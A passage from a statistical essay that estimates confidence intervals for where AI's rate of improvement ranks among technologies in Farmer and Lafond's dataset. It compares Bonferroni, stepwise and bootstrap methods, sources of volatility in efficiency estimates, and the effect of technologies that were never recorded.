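| Polyester fibre | 0.98 | 7.55 | 2.23 / 4.78 | 3.63 | 2.25 / 4.94 |
| Nuclear electricity | 1.23 | 9.03 | 2.18 / 4.48 | 4.50 | 2.24 / 4.85 |

At a volatility of 0.40 and without a correction for multiple comparisons, AI improves significantly faster than everything except DNA sequencing, so the interval on its rank is 1 to 2. With a Bonferroni correction, AI is no longer significantly faster than hard disks or transistors either, and the interval widens to 1 to 4. AI improves more than twice as fast as transistors, but the difference narrowly misses the significance threshold.

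At a volatility of 0.85, the confidence interval on AI's rank is 1 to 4 without a correction for multiple comparisons. With a Bonferroni correction it is 1 to 67, because AI's rate of improvement is then not significantly higher than that of any other technology, even nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

The interval of 1 to 67 is wide because so few years of data make the Bonferroni threshold very strict, so it isn't evidence that AI might improve more slowly than milk. AI's standard error is 0.27, and the threshold for most rivals is nearly five standard errors. AI would need a lead of about 1.3 over such a rival, which is more than its own rate of 1.10. By that standard, AI couldn't be shown to improve at all, although an ordinary test of whether its rate is above zero gives p = 0.003. The interval also changes abruptly with volatility. It is 1 to 6 at a volatility of 0.60,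 but its upper end is about 65 at 0.70, because nearly all the slow technologies cross the threshold together.

Since AI has the highest measured rate on the list, no technology can be significantly faster, and the lower end of the interval on its rank is always 1. An analyst could therefore put the whole 5% error allowance on the upper end. At a volatility of 0.85, this narrows the uncorrected interval to 1 to 2, but with the Bonferroni correction it only moves the upper end from 67 to 66. The choice is legitimate only if the analyst makes it before seeing that AI came first.

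Autocorrelation can widen the interval. With Farmer and Lafond's higher value (θ = 0.63), the uncorrected interval stays at ranks 1–2 for the steadier AI but widens from ranks 1–4 to ranks 1–6 for the more volatile one. The joint interval, with a Bonferroni correction for all 2,211 pairs, is wider still. Even the steadier AI can't be distinguished from any of the five fast technologies, so its interval extends to at least rank 6.

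### Why Bonferroni is too strict, and what a bootstrap changes

The Bonferroni correction adds up the error rates of the 66 tests, which is exact only if no two tests can go wrong together. But every test uses the same estimate of AI's rate, so if AI had ten lucky years, its estimated lead is too large in all 66 comparisons. If two chemicals' rates have standard errors of 0.02, the errors in AI's estimated leads over them have a correlation of about 0.98 when AI's volatility is 0.40 and 0.99 when it is 0.85. The 61 comparisons with slower technologies therefore behave almost like a single test, and correcting for 61 tests is excessive.

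A bootstrap accounts for the overlap between the tests. In the version that Chetverikov and colleagues describe, a computer draws a random error for each technology from a normal distribution with that technology's standard error. It calculates the 66 differences between pairs of these errors, divides each difference by its standard error, and records the largest absolute value. It repeats this thousands of times and uses the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed as the multiplier for every comparison.

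For Farmer and Lafond's table, the multiplier is roughly 2.6 when AI's volatility is 0.40 and 2.35 when it is 0.85, compared with 3.37 for Bonferroni under the same normal distribution. The multiplier is lower at the higher volatility because AI's own error makes up more of every difference, so the tests are more correlated.

Normal draws assume the volatilities are known, which understates the uncertainty when they are estimated from ten yearly changes. Roughly correcting for this raises the two multipliers to about 3.2 and 2.8. The interval for AI's rank is then 1 to 2 at the lower volatility and 1 to 6 at the higher one.

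Mogstad and colleagues also offer a stepwise improvement. Once the first round has identified some technologies as slower, later rounds account for fewer comparisons and can use a lower threshold. The gain is modest because the procedure must still limit the risk of declaring a technology slower when it is really faster.

| Method | K = 0.40 | K = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
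| Bonferroni | 1 to 4 | 1 to 67 |
| Bonferroni, stepwise | 1 to 3 | 1 to 67 |
| Bootstrap, normal errors | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 or 5 |
| Bootstrap, allowing for estimated volatility | 1 to 2 | 1 to 6 |

DRAM is almost exactly on the threshold in the bootstrap with normal errors, so the upper end of that interval could be 4 or 5. The last row is the most sensible summary of the example because it accounts for both the shared error and the short record.

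A simpler bootstrap does not give a valid confidence interval for AI's rank. It redraws all the rates, ranks the technologies again each time, and reports the middle 95% of AI's ranks. AI would come first in about 83% of the draws at a volatility of 0.40, and in about 76% at 0.85. But the draws centre on the measured rates, which already include luck. If several technologies have nearly equal true rates, the redrawn rankings partly reproduce the order that chance gave them. Al Mohamad and colleagues simulated ten nearly equal institutions and found that joint intervals from a bootstrap of this type contained the true ranks only 37% of the time, instead of 95%.

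All the valid methods still rely on assumptions that are hard to meet with a ten-year record. Mogstad and colleagues' guarantees hold for large samples, and their simulations used 100 or 200 observations per group, while Farmer and Lafond's series have between 7 and 78 yearly changes. In *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, Chandra and Xie (2025) propose a method whose coverage holds in small samples. It simulates the random noise behind the data many times and keeps the rankings compatible with the observed data. To apply it to technologies, researchers would still have to assume how the noise behaves, including how strongly one year's shock carries over into the next.

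AI's volatility is also a guess here, and it could be higher than 0.85. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain in language-model efficiency (on the log scale) to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If a gain that large had arrived in one year of a ten-year record, the volatility would be above 2, and even an uncorrected test could not show that AI was improving. This is an extreme case, because developers adopted Transformers over several years, but a smooth-looking efficiency trend may still rest on very few independent events.

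### The same test for other AI measures

Published error bars can replace an assumed volatility. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate from 231 language models, released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a log rate of 0.99 per year, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.85. The interval is lopsided, so the implied standard error is 0.21 from its lower half alone and 0.32 from its full width. Without a correction, AI's rank is 1 to 3 with the smaller standard error and 1 to 6 with the larger.

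METR's time horizon grows at 1.35 a year, with a standard error of 0.35 when modelled as a random walk. This gives an uncorrected interval of 1 to 4 for its rank, with DRAM again almost on the threshold. METR's own interval for the growth rate is much narrower and would give a rank interval of 1 to 2. The choice of noise model therefore affects the rank more than the difference between a rate of 1.10 and one of 1.35.

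Computation per dollar improves at 0.26 a year and ranks 6th. It sits in a wide gap between polyester fibre and laser diodes, but the ten-year margin of error is about as large as the gap, so its rank is uncertain. The uncorrected interval is 5th to 7th with a volatility of 0.19, which Farmer and Lafond's curve predicts for this rate of improvement, and 4th to about 13th with the 0.22 that their line predicts.

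A small change in volatility has such a large effect because eight technologies, including solar panels, have rates of about 0.10, so they all stop being significantly slower than AI chips at nearly the same volatility. Even at the lower volatility, the Bonferroni interval is 1 to 66. If the drift stayed constant, twenty years of data would reduce the standard error by nearly a third, which would help more than any refinement of the test.

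The efficiency estimate by Ho and colleagues ranges from 1× to 50×. Treating that range as a 95% interval gives a standard error of about 1.0 on the log scale. AI's lead over nuclear electricity is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance, so the confidence interval on AI's rank runs from 1 to 67 before any correction for multiple tests.

Most of that width comes from k, the capability gained per unit of extra computation. The three model families that supply it lead to very different rank intervals:

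| Model family | Yearly gain and 95% interval | AI's rank, no correction |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 5× (2× to 10×) | 1 to 2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4× (1× to 10×) | 1 to 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20× (7× to 50×) | 1 |
| All three | 6× (1× to 50×) | 1 to 67 |

Even the narrow rank intervals would widen if progress follows a random walk. A better estimate of k would reduce the uncertainty in AI's rank more than adding any number of technologies to the comparison.

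Analysts' choices can matter even more. A reader of the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected in a comment that its detailed results run from 1.15 to 2.65 × 10¹⁶. An interval that reflects only sampling error cannot describe a spread like that.

The scale of the experiment is another such choice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares an estimated efficiency gain of 22,000× over ten years with 32× from Moore's law, or 1.00 a year against 0.35. But at a small scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from algorithms could be only 20×, or 0.30 a year, which would put AI in 6th place, behind transistors. Both estimates of AI's gain cover the same period, and a rank interval calculated from one would not reflect the other.

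### Technologies that nobody recorded

Every interval so far treats Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies as the whole field. AI's rank among all technologies is

rank = 1 + recorded technologies that are faster + unrecorded technologies that are faster

The tests cover only the recorded technologies. If u unrecorded technologies improve faster than AI, both ends of the interval rise by u. With five such technologies, for example, an interval of 1 to 2 becomes 6 to 7.

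Two sources give a rough guide to u. Taken literally, the patent estimates of Singh and colleagues include at least 20 domains that improve faster than 1.10 a year. Farmer and Lafond's table includes no technology that improves this fast, which puts an upper limit of 4.4% on the share of technologies that do. That limit would allow about 77 of the 1,757 patent domains to improve this fast, or roughly twice as many if fast technologies were half as likely as others to be recorded.

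| AI measure and method | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 5 | u = 20 | u = 77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, K = 0.40, bootstrap | 2 | 3 | 7 | 22 | 79 |
| 3× a year, K = 0.85, no correction | 4 | 5 | 9 | 24 | 81 |
| 3× a year, K = 0.85, bootstrap | 6 | 7 | 11 | 26 | 83 |
| Chips, K = 0.19, no correction | 7 | 8 | 12 | 27 | 84 |
| 1× to 50× a year, no correction | 67 | 68 | 72 | 87 | 144 |

If AI improves at a steady 3× a year, uncertainty in the measured rates adds only one place to the interval, so two missing technologies would matter more. At a volatility of 0.85, that uncertainty adds three to five places, and missing technologies matter more once there are more than about five. If AI's rate could be anywhere from 1× to 50× a year, uncertainty about that rate matters most unless dozens of faster technologies are missing.

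The table also understates how much AI's interval could change if researchers recorded the missing technologies. A newly recorded technology raises the upper end if it is hard to tell apart from AI, even if it improved more slowly. Suppose someone finds ten yearly changes for a storage technology that improved at 0.60 a year with a volatility of 0.45. If AI's own volatility is 0.40, its lead of 0.50 is 2.6 standard errors, so the storage technology is significantly slower and AI's interval stays the same. If AI's volatility is 0.85, the lead is only 1.6 standard errors and the upper end rises by one.

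Mogstad and colleagues found the same effect when they lengthened their list. Among the 50 most populous areas of the United States, the rank intervals were fairly narrow. In the national ranking of hundreds of areas, it was rarely possible to say with confidence whether a given area had high or low mobility. Technologies missing from the datasets probably resemble the smaller areas, since their records are likely to be short and noisy.

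For AI chips, missing technologies are by far the largest source of uncertainty in the rank. About 17% of the 1,757 patent domains, or roughly 300, have estimated improvement rates of 0.25 a year or faster, while Farmer and Lafond's table has five technologies faster than AI chips. The percentile changes much less, from 92% on Farmer and Lafond's list to about 83% among the patent domains.
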